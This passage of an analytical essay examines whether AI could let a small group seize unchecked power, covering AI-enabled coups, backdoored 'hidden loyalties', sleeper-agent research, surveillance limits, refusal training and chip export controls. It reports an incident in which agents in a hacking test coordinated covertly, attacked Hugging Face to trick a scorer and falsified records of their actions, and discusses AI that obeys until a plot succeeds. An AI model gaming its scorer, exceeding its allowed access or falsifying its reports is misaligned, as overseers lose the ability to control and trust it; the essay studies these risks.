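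Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet, and they changed only its instructions. A company that trained a model specifically to persuade might do better. The researchers also chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on views about abortion or in a presidential election.

The two experiments are consistent if persuasion requires people both to receive a message and to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. AI is very good at getting people to accept a message, but reaching them is as hard as ever. Suppose a campaign got 5 per cent of voters to have an open conversation and raised support among them by 21 points. Support among all voters would rise by about 1 point, which could decide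 a close election but would not let anyone rule a country.

Nobody argued back in these experiments, whereas voters hear from opponents, newspapers and relatives, and the opponents can rent much the same models. AI outreach may also lose a campaign some goodwill, which is the subject of *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). An actor who wanted its AI to be the only voice would have to shut down the others. That would take courts, police and control of the networks, so the actor would already need the power it hoped to gain through persuasion.

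The more realistic danger is that opposing sides of a dispute will rely on models from the same few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those companies could then tilt the dispute by deciding what their models will and won't argue for. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, which was so clumsy that many people noticed. A subtler bias would still appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can find it by asking many chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. This check works as long as outsiders are free to publish what they find and users have another chatbot to switch to.

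## Whose obedience a ruler with AI still needs

Courts, police forces and phone networks depend on people, who can refuse orders. Such refusal has long been a check on rulers, and the third premise requires that check to fail. AI might make it fail by doing the work of the people who could refuse, but the ruler would then depend on the AI to obey.

### Why rulers need helpers

Around 1550 a French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, asked why so many people obey a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that they lend him theirs. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he told them. He argued that they seldom do so because five or six people profit directly from the tyrant's favour, six hundred profit from those six, and six thousand from the six hundred, until a large part of the country has a stake in the regime.

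David Hume similarly argued in 1741 that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues turned this idea into a theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). A ruler has to keep the support of a "winning coalition", whose members come from a larger "selectorate" of people who could serve in one. If the coalition has 50 members and the selectorate 10,000, a member who helps to overthrow the ruler has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, so the present ruler can keep members loyal with small rewards. But if the ruler needs five specialists and the country has only ten, a specialist who changes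 sides has about a 50 per cent chance of being needed again, so the ruler has to offer much more to keep them loyal.

Coup plotters also need other people's cooperation. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so each one does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. In August 1991 the Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev failed to create that impression. Boris Yeltsin defied them from the top of a tank, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

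Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of helpers matters. If a plot needs n people, and each goes along with probability p whatever the others do, then:

P(everyone goes along) = pⁿ

| Helpers needed | Each complies with probability 90% | Each complies with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |

These probabilities are invented, and the assumption that people decide independently is wrong if Singh is right. Officers who watch one another will tend to comply together or refuse together, so a plot that needs 50 of them may have a much higher chance of success than 0.5 per cent.

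The formula also assumes that nobody can replace a person who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. If a ruler needs 50 commanders and each obeys with probability 90 per cent, having 60 to call on instead of 50 raises the chance of getting enough from 0.5 per cent to about 97 per cent. A secret plotter can't use spare people in this way, because anyone who refuses can warn the target. Needing fewer helpers therefore benefits a plotter more than an established ruler who can give orders openly.

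### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. They argue that once AI is more capable than people, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson discusses the argument at length in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

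One danger is that a president could stop needing the consent of officials and soldiers by replacing them with AI systems that obey the president rather than the law. A general may refuse an illegal order and a clerk may leak it, but an AI system that obeys whoever is in charge would do neither.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about hidden loyalties. The people who build an AI system might secretly make it loyal to themselves, so that it passed its tests, worked normally for years and then served them at a decisive moment. As AI does more of the work of building new AI, it might pass such a loyalty on to its successors without anyone else joining the plot. Some evidence suggests that a planted behaviour can be hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only when they saw a particular cue, and standard safety training did not reliably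 stop it. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a loyalty that could guide a model through a coup would be much more complicated than a reaction to a cue.

The remaining danger is that senior people in an AI company or a government project could keep the strongest system to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons. The institutions that might stop them would have weaker AI, but a rival company only a few months behind could still help a government defend itself.

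The three dangers are more serious in combination. For example, the head of an AI company might use exclusive access to a powerful model to plant a hidden loyalty in the company's AI systems, which would otherwise take a team of engineers, any of whom might talk. The armed forces might then buy those systems because they worked better than anyone else's. By the time of the coup, the plotter would need few soldiers, because the army would have replaced many of them with these systems.

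AI workers also would not refuse independently of one another, because copies of one model have had the same training. If one copy would obey an order, nearly all of them probably would. A plotter who needed n copies to obey would therefore have a chance close to p, the chance that a single copy obeys, instead of pⁿ. For the same reason, Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a plotter had a 30 per cent chance of corrupting any one supplier and had to corrupt three, the chance of success would be under 3 per cent.

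As of late 2026, no army has replaced most of its soldiers. Ukraine and Russia use enormous numbers of drones, but people still build, supply and launch them. Plotters might not need a fully robotic army, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. A modest robotic force could do what those battalions did, while AI spread confusion among everyone else.

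Still, a coup captures only one country. To rule the world, the winner would have to take over a state that already dominated all the others, or use the captured state's AI to dominate them. A coup would therefore make the third premise easier to satisfy but help little with the first two.

### Losing leverage without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the power to refuse even if nobody set out to take it. It argues that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and willing. It is easy to overlook how much depends on this need, because every society so far has had it.

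Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of that output. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to depend less on people as both consumers and workers if AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for them at nearly every mental task. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Families and employers would spend less on training people for jobs that AI might soon do, which would speed up the change. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of citizens' earnings would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

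The change could be comfortable at first. In the milder version, people grow richer in absolute terms through investments or a basic income while their influence over the economy shrinks. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many cannot afford necessities. The safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose against plotters would not help much, because the process might not involve any. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

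Some governments already get much of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. The Gulf monarchies fund much of their spending with oil and gas, and their citizens have little say in how they are ruled. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Politicians in rich democracies are also afraid to cut pensions, because retired people vote even though they do little paid work. These cases suggest that established institutions can protect people who have no economic leverage, but they are only partly reassuring, because working people still staff the courts and the ministries that pay out the pensions and oil money.

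*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is one of its two main targets. Workers losing their jobs, for example, would still have votes for some time and might use them to slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would weaken this resistance by using their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. That is possible, but it would have to work in every important country, or at least in enough of them that the rest could not compete.

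Gradual disempowerment does not by itself produce an absolute ruler, because it might leave many companies, states and AI systems competing with no one in charge. But it would deprive people of strikes and tax revolts as weapons. If someone later tried to seize power, people could still disobey, though this would have little effect on anything the ruler needed.

### What autocrats have done with AI

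Dictators have more reason than most people to want obedient machines. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) writes that AI gives them scale, speed and efficiency, but also finds that activists use it to organise and to expose corruption. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier addressed the narrower question of whether AI could replace a dictator's henchmen in *Foreign Affairs*, and *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises their argument.

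A capable general is useful in a war but is also the person best placed to stage a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. A ruler can use AI to escape this trade-off between competence and loyalty, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

China has tried using AI to monitor officials. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or favouring relatives. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who still had enough power to get rid of it. However, the system predates today's models, and a determined national leader might have overruled them.

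There is less evidence for replacement. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and that they need no salary and can't be arrested. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked on to a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are predictions and plans, and officials have reason to exaggerate them.

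Gunitsky and Schneier expect such projects to leave rulers dependent on a smaller group, the engineers who build and maintain the systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. Because a ruler cannot judge the engineers' work, they could delay an alert by a few hours or stop a camera from recognising a face without anyone in the palace knowing. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries mutinied in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler in that position would rely on software and the people who run it.

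Their best evidence that rulers already fear losing such people also comes from Russia. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave them deferments from military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. This fits Bueno de Mesquita's theory, in which people who are hard to replace can demand more for their loyalty. But Russia also needs these workers for its banks, phone networks and weapons, so the favours show that they are valuable in general and are only weak evidence about who guards the president.

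Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi, which gives both companies and the US government, which regulates them, some control over it.

The argument about engineers depends on how long AI will need them. Gunitsky says it will need them for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run themselves. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi side with Gunitsky in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, arguing that even AGI would not bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". But AI already writes much of the leading companies' code. If it could also maintain and retrain itself, the ruler might need nobody except the AI, or perhaps two or three people who could shut it down. By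 the arithmetic above, a plot that needs only two helpers looks very dangerous even if both have doubts.

The digital praetorians would not protect anyone else either. The Roman guard could remove an emperor, but it did so for its own benefit, and his subjects remained under an emperor's rule.

### Seeing and enforcing

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) raises a different objection, about the surveillance itself. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes many harmless people and angers their friends and relatives, and if it is high, the regime misses real opponents. The paper calls this the "calibration dilemma" and argues that more data and better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

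An invented example shows how much the rarity of real threats matters. In a country of 10 million people, 1,000 are plotting against the ruler.

| Threshold | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90% of plotters, wrongly flags 1% of others) | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 |
| High (catches 50% of plotters, wrongly flags 0.1% of others) | 500 | 500 | about 10,000 |

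With the low threshold, fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is a plotter, even though the system classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly.

China's government regulates these settings. Since March 2022 it has required large platforms to register the details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and to update the entry when they change the system. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first to file. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a sign of a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. Local officials tighten control because their superiors judge them on stability, and Beijing loosens it when the public reacts. Their main example of this "threshold whiplash" is the end of the zero-covid policy. Officials had enforced lockdowns rigidly for almost three years. In November 2022 people protested in the streets with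 blank sheets of paper, and the government dropped most of the rules on 7 December.

The example shows that an autocratic government can overreach and retreat, but AI played only a small part in it. Officials imposed the lockdowns on whole cities, regardless of any computer predictions about the people in them. China's economy was also suffering, which might have forced a change even without the protests.

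AI could also make the dilemma less severe. Following up 100,000 suspects by hand would overwhelm a secret police force, but AI agents could investigate them all. Suppose a second check also catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The list would shrink to 810 plotters and about 1,000 harmless people, so nearly half the people on it would be guilty. In practice the two checks would share some mistakes, because both would rely on much the same records and a careful plotter would try to look ordinary in all of them. Some rulers also don't much mind harming innocent people. Stalin stayed in power after Soviet courts and secret police had almost 700,000 people shot in 1937 and 1938, most of them guilty of nothing.

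Fear also makes the data from which AI learns less informative, because people who expect punishment hide what they think. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In an experiment with Chinese data, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people showed their real opinions, and more data did not easily fix it. Today's general-purpose models learn from text from all over the world, so they may recognise a disguised complaint that an earlier censor would have missed, but they still cannot detect an opinion that someone has been too frightened to express.

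Even with a perfect list of opponents, a ruler still needs someone to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the henchmen who do this can shirk, defect or disobey. Robots might eventually make the arrests, but arresting an unwilling person in a crowded building is much harder for a machine than finding that person's name.

Paper files and separate databases once gave officials some room to resist. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can slow down or refuse abusive orders partly because politicians can't see everything they do, and that AI is letting politicians see more by merging records once kept in separate systems. Her argument applies to elected leaders too. A leader who could identify and remove every disloyal official would not have to automate the civil service, since most of the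 remaining officials would probably obey.

### Would the AI obey?

In the scenarios so far, the plotter's AI does what the plotter wants. An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that it would. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into pieces of software, and it meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

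In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed parts of them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the group.

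The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

The main facts are clear, although METR's inquiry had limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long to read in full themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

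OpenAI owned the models, wrote the rules and ran the system, yet hundreds of its agents did something it had neither asked for nor wanted. Each agent could also see that many others were taking part, which solved the problem that Singh thinks decides a coup. A ruler who replaced officials with AI agents because officials conspire might find that agents conspire too, and faster. The falsified records are also a problem, because the ruler would have to rely on such records to tell whether the agents were loyal.

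The incident is weaker evidence about a bid for power. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, so they were already looking for ways to break into systems. Their attack faded when many of their runs ended, which means they still depended on OpenAI's computers. A plotter might also watch a few hundred agents more closely than OpenAI watched tens of thousands.

But the plotter would have fewer people to watch the AI, because someone who uses AI to avoid relying on colleagues cannot then ask them to check it. An honest project can have many engineers look for signs that a model is deceiving them, while a secret one has to trust the model with more power and less supervision. A coup attempt would therefore give an AI system with its own goals an unusually good opportunity to pursue them.

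If alignment fails, the would-be ruler loses, but everyone else is not necessarily safe. When a general refuses to march, the soldiers stay in their barracks and the government survives. But an AI system that ignored its owner after disarming the army and taking over the communications network would still control both, and no court or legislature could make it give them back. The AI system, rather than any person, would then hold unchecked power.

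The outcome depends on how alignment fails. An erratic AI might wreck the plot early, as an incompetent accomplice would, and leave the courts and the army intact. The dangerous case is an AI that works reliably until the plotter has won and then disobeys. Early success would not rule this out, because an obedient AI and a patient, disobedient one would both perform well at first. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not necessarily one who feared that a rival was about to win.

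### AI that refuses to help

Developers could also train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution for its Claude models, a description of how it wants them to think and behave, published in January 2026. Anthropic argues that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of those whose cooperation is needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

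OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises it around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models therefore ordinarily follow instructions, so protection against a power grab depends more on the boundaries than on a model's general disposition to help.

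If such training works, it becomes an advantage that copies of a model behave alike. A plotter can usually find some officers who will obey an illegal order, but if one copy of a model refuses, the next will probably refuse too. Copies may not be quite as uniform as this assumes, though. In the July incident, the agent that stayed out decided differently from hundreds of others in the same test, and its refusal did not stop them.

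A plotter could also hide the purpose of the work. Few of the people or AI agents contributing to a coup would need to see the whole plan. One agent might analyse the army's chain of command, another test the security of a television network and a third draft an emergency decree, each believing that it was helping with a training exercise. Human helpers can be fooled too, but they talk to each other after work and read the news, while an agent may know only what is in its instructions. Even an agent that saw everything might have trouble judging a real dispute, such as a contested election in which each candidate accused the other of staging a coup.

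The more basic objection is that whoever trains the model can change it. The head of an AI company who wanted an obedient version could have staff retrain it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model without permission, and people routinely remove these models' refusals after downloading them. Anthropic's constitution does not require Claude to prevent this. If people inside the company tried to misuse Claude or retrain it without authority, Claude is supposed to withdraw its help and become passive, without lying to them, sabotaging their work, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown.

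Anthropic stops there because developers do not yet know how to make sure that a model has good values. If a model fought retraining whenever it believed it was right, its developers could not correct it when it was wrong. But the same rule leaves a model with good values unable to resist people who would retrain it to do harm. Giving the model more freedom to resist would reduce the danger from its owner but increase the danger from the model itself.

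Refusal can still make a plot harder. Retraining a leading model takes chips, time and some skilled people, any of whom may object or talk to a journalist. If the company relies on its present model to do most of the research, that model may refuse to help build an obedient successor. These obstacles are greatest for an outsider or a middle-ranking employee. Those best placed to attempt a coup, such as a chief executive with a few trusted engineers or a government that has taken over the company, face the smallest obstacles. Outsiders can question a public model to see whether it still refuses, but they can't question a model that the company keeps for its own use.

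## Governments, law and suppliers as checks

A plotter who could count on the soldiers, the officials and the AI would still face governments, courts and chipmakers. Which of these matters most depends on who is trying to take over. The head of an AI company has the best AI but no army. Elected presidents and prime ministers command armies, but voters can remove them at the next election. An autocrat has few rivals at home, though most leading AI companies are abroad.

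### Who is most likely to get past the checks

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23 per cent or so chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. (The author's name is a pseudonym used on the forum LessWrong.) If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent.

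Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of that figure. In the two likeliest scenarios, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company-led routes add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can notice when one of its own companies is gaining power and is strong enough to step in.

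These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Splitting a large guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add data. The reason for ranking companies below governments is more useful than the percentages because other people can test it.

The 23 per cent estimate also measures something slightly different from computational absolutism. It would count control by a group of 24 people, even though they might block one another, as the factions in the invented company did. And if a democracy dominated every other country, the estimate would leave it out as long as its voters stayed in charge, even though foreigners would have no check on it.

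| Check | Company leader | Elected head of government | Autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and police | Has to defeat them, deceive them or win them over | Commands them within legal limits | Commands them |
| Courts, legislature and voters | Must obey courts and regulators | Can lose in court or at an election | Mostly controls them |
| Access to the best AI | Already has it | Has to buy it or take it over | Has to catch up with foreign companies |
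| Access to chips | Needs willing suppliers | If American, can restrict other people's supply | Faces export controls |

All three would also have to deal with nuclear-armed rivals.

### A state that depends on one company

Cotra describes how a company might escape its government's control without fighting it. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud and killing, the police, auditors and armies will need AI to defend against it. If an intelligence explosion leaves one company's systems far ahead of everyone else's, the state will have to rely on that company for defence. In her example, people would depend on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would be like a state whose entire staff were foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

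Keeping several companies level with one another would prevent this, but Cotra thinks that would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave developers less time to work on alignment. She prefers two other measures:

- Companies would have to sell outsiders any model that they use internally.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model to do something different.

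The sales rule would end a company's private lead, which outsiders cannot now measure. Governments and rivals could test the newest model and use it to defend themselves. But access to a model is much less useful without chips to run it on. If a company used half its chips for its own projects and let the army rent 1 per cent, it would run 50 times as many copies of the model as the army. The rule would also put dangerous skills on sale sooner, including hacking skills that a company might otherwise hold back until others had fixed their software.

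Training models to obey the law would deal with the double agents if the law is clear and someone outside the company can check the training. Cotra accepts that both measures need a third party to verify compliance. Anthropic has let METR examine internal data, but it did so voluntarily and could redact what METR published. An inspector would need a legal right to enter and to report its findings.

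### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Stancliff wondered why technology companies never cut off a government they objected to. In 2026 Anthropic took a more limited step when it refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared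 Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations in March. According to DW, she said the government was free to stop buying from Anthropic but seemed to be punishing the company for public criticism. In August she ruled the designation illegal. Her ruling, quoted by Fortune (2026), found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and could not state any basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

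On 25 September, however, the Washington court, ruling under the other law, upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national security risk.

The Pentagon achieved its main aim of no longer depending on a supplier that could refuse its demands. By September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept its restrictions and, subject to an appeal, won its case against the wider punishment. It lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, which was small compared with its total revenue.

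The outcome is evidence for nonplus's view that governments can handle companies, at least for now. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because Google, OpenAI and xAI were already supplying it with models that were nearly as good. In Cotra's scenario there is no such alternative. Even with several replacements available, the department gave itself six months to switch, twice the lead of about three months that the best public models have over the best open-weight ones. A company whose AI was improving very fast might become indispensable before its government had finished switching.

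The case also bears on what Cotra means by obeying the law. A model trained to obey the law rather than its developer would have given the Pentagon roughly what it asked for, "any lawful use". Such a model offers weak protection against uses that legislators have not yet banned, and the executive's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is legal. This puts the executive in a similar position to Bodin's king, who was the sole judge of the limits on his power.

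### What the law requires of AI companies

Much of what governments and companies agreed in the autumn of 2026 does not bind anyone. At a White House lunch on 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment alongside President Trump. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises it as self-regulation that has become state policy. The signatories called it "morally binding", but no public authority receives reports under it or can punish a company that ignores it. An outside auditor reports to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said is each company's own board.

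Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Controls during training, a team to prevent intrusions, an outside auditor | Nobody outside the company |
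| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody |
| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI must answer for the attack on Hugging Face | A court, if the state wins |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case has only begun. If California won, a judge could enforce the decision without OpenAI's consent, and other developers would learn that they may be liable for what their agents do.

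The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers of the four. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which leading models passed some years ago. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

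The EU AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. A plotter would be most likely to use these exempt or uncovered systems. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. But its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for such a company.

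Fines deter companies that expect to stay in business under the same government, but they would mean little to someone who expected to control that government. Against a bid for power, the useful parts of these laws are those that force companies to disclose information early enough for someone to act.

Disclosure has recently been poor. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-year. Researchers at the independent lab Transluce found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. In August OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it sent a message to a public mailbox.

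This should reduce confidence in the 8 per cent figure, since nonplus relies on the government seeing a company become too powerful. For illustration, if the figure assumes that governments would stop three out of four companies that could otherwise succeed, it would rise to 16 per cent if they stopped only half. Still, a company's data centres, revenue and factories are much easier to see than a few agents on a website. A bid for control would be hard to hide if it required the company to build weapons or outgrow a country, but might not be if it required only hacking or a hidden loyalty.

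### Chips as a check and a lever

Every candidate also needs chips, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs more than half of the world's AI computing power but has no factories of its own, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those Google designs for itself. It prints the finest patterns with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Each machine uses mirrors from the German company Zeiss to focus extreme ultraviolet light onto a disc of silicon. Other companies, mainly in South Korea, supply the fast memory that goes beside the finished chip.

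Any of these suppliers could delay a company or state that alarmed them, but cutting off a buyer would not affect the chips it already has. Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switch. Suppose an actor owns 15 per cent of the world's AI compute when its suppliers cut it off, and everyone else's stock doubles each year. The actor's share would fall to 8 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two. That would be a severe handicap in a long contest but would hardly matter in a three-month takeover. Someone planning a takeover could also wait until after a large delivery.

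Governments also restrict whom suppliers can sell to. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China.

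Export controls on chips are the main external check on the leader of China, the autocrat with the best chance of using computing power to gain unchecked control. They help explain why Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, though smugglers get some chips past them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips illegally. The controls have done less to hold back the quality of Chinese models, the best of which are only months behind the leading models. To overtake the democracies, a Chinese leader would need them to slow down or China to make far more of its own chips. That leader would also depend on the engineers whom Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians.

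The same chokepoints give an American president power. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, including some members of NATO. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the money from those sales. Neither policy needed a vote in Congress. A government that can decide which countries get AI chips can reward obedience and punish defiance without using military force. It can do the same to domestic companies that need permission to sell abroad.

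Other countries can also apply pressure by withholding supplies or cooperation. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which chip equipment and many weapons need, and in 2025 it used export licences to put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to cooperate with an American leader who had seized power, though Taiwan relies on American support against China. This mutual dependence makes it harder for anyone to gain control alone. It lasts only until one side can make the whole chain of products at home, which advanced AI might help it do.

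### When the government is the danger

Anything that helps a government control AI companies also helps whoever controls the government. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought a company overpowering the state was less likely than partial or full nationalisation, in which the executive branch would decide what goals developers gave their models and which models they could release.

The Forethought estimates show how nationalisation could increase the total risk. If company-led routes account for 8 of the 23 percentage points, the other routes, most of which involve a head of government, account for about 15. If nationalisation halved the company-led risk to 4 points but raised the remaining risk by more than about a quarter, the total would rise. That could easily happen, because an elected leader normally lacks exclusive access to the best AI, and nationalisation would provide it.

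A democratic leader and a company could also join forces. The company has the AI, and the leader has the army and the legal authority, so each could remove the other's main obstacle. Outsiders might struggle to tell the early stages of such an alliance from an ordinary government contract.

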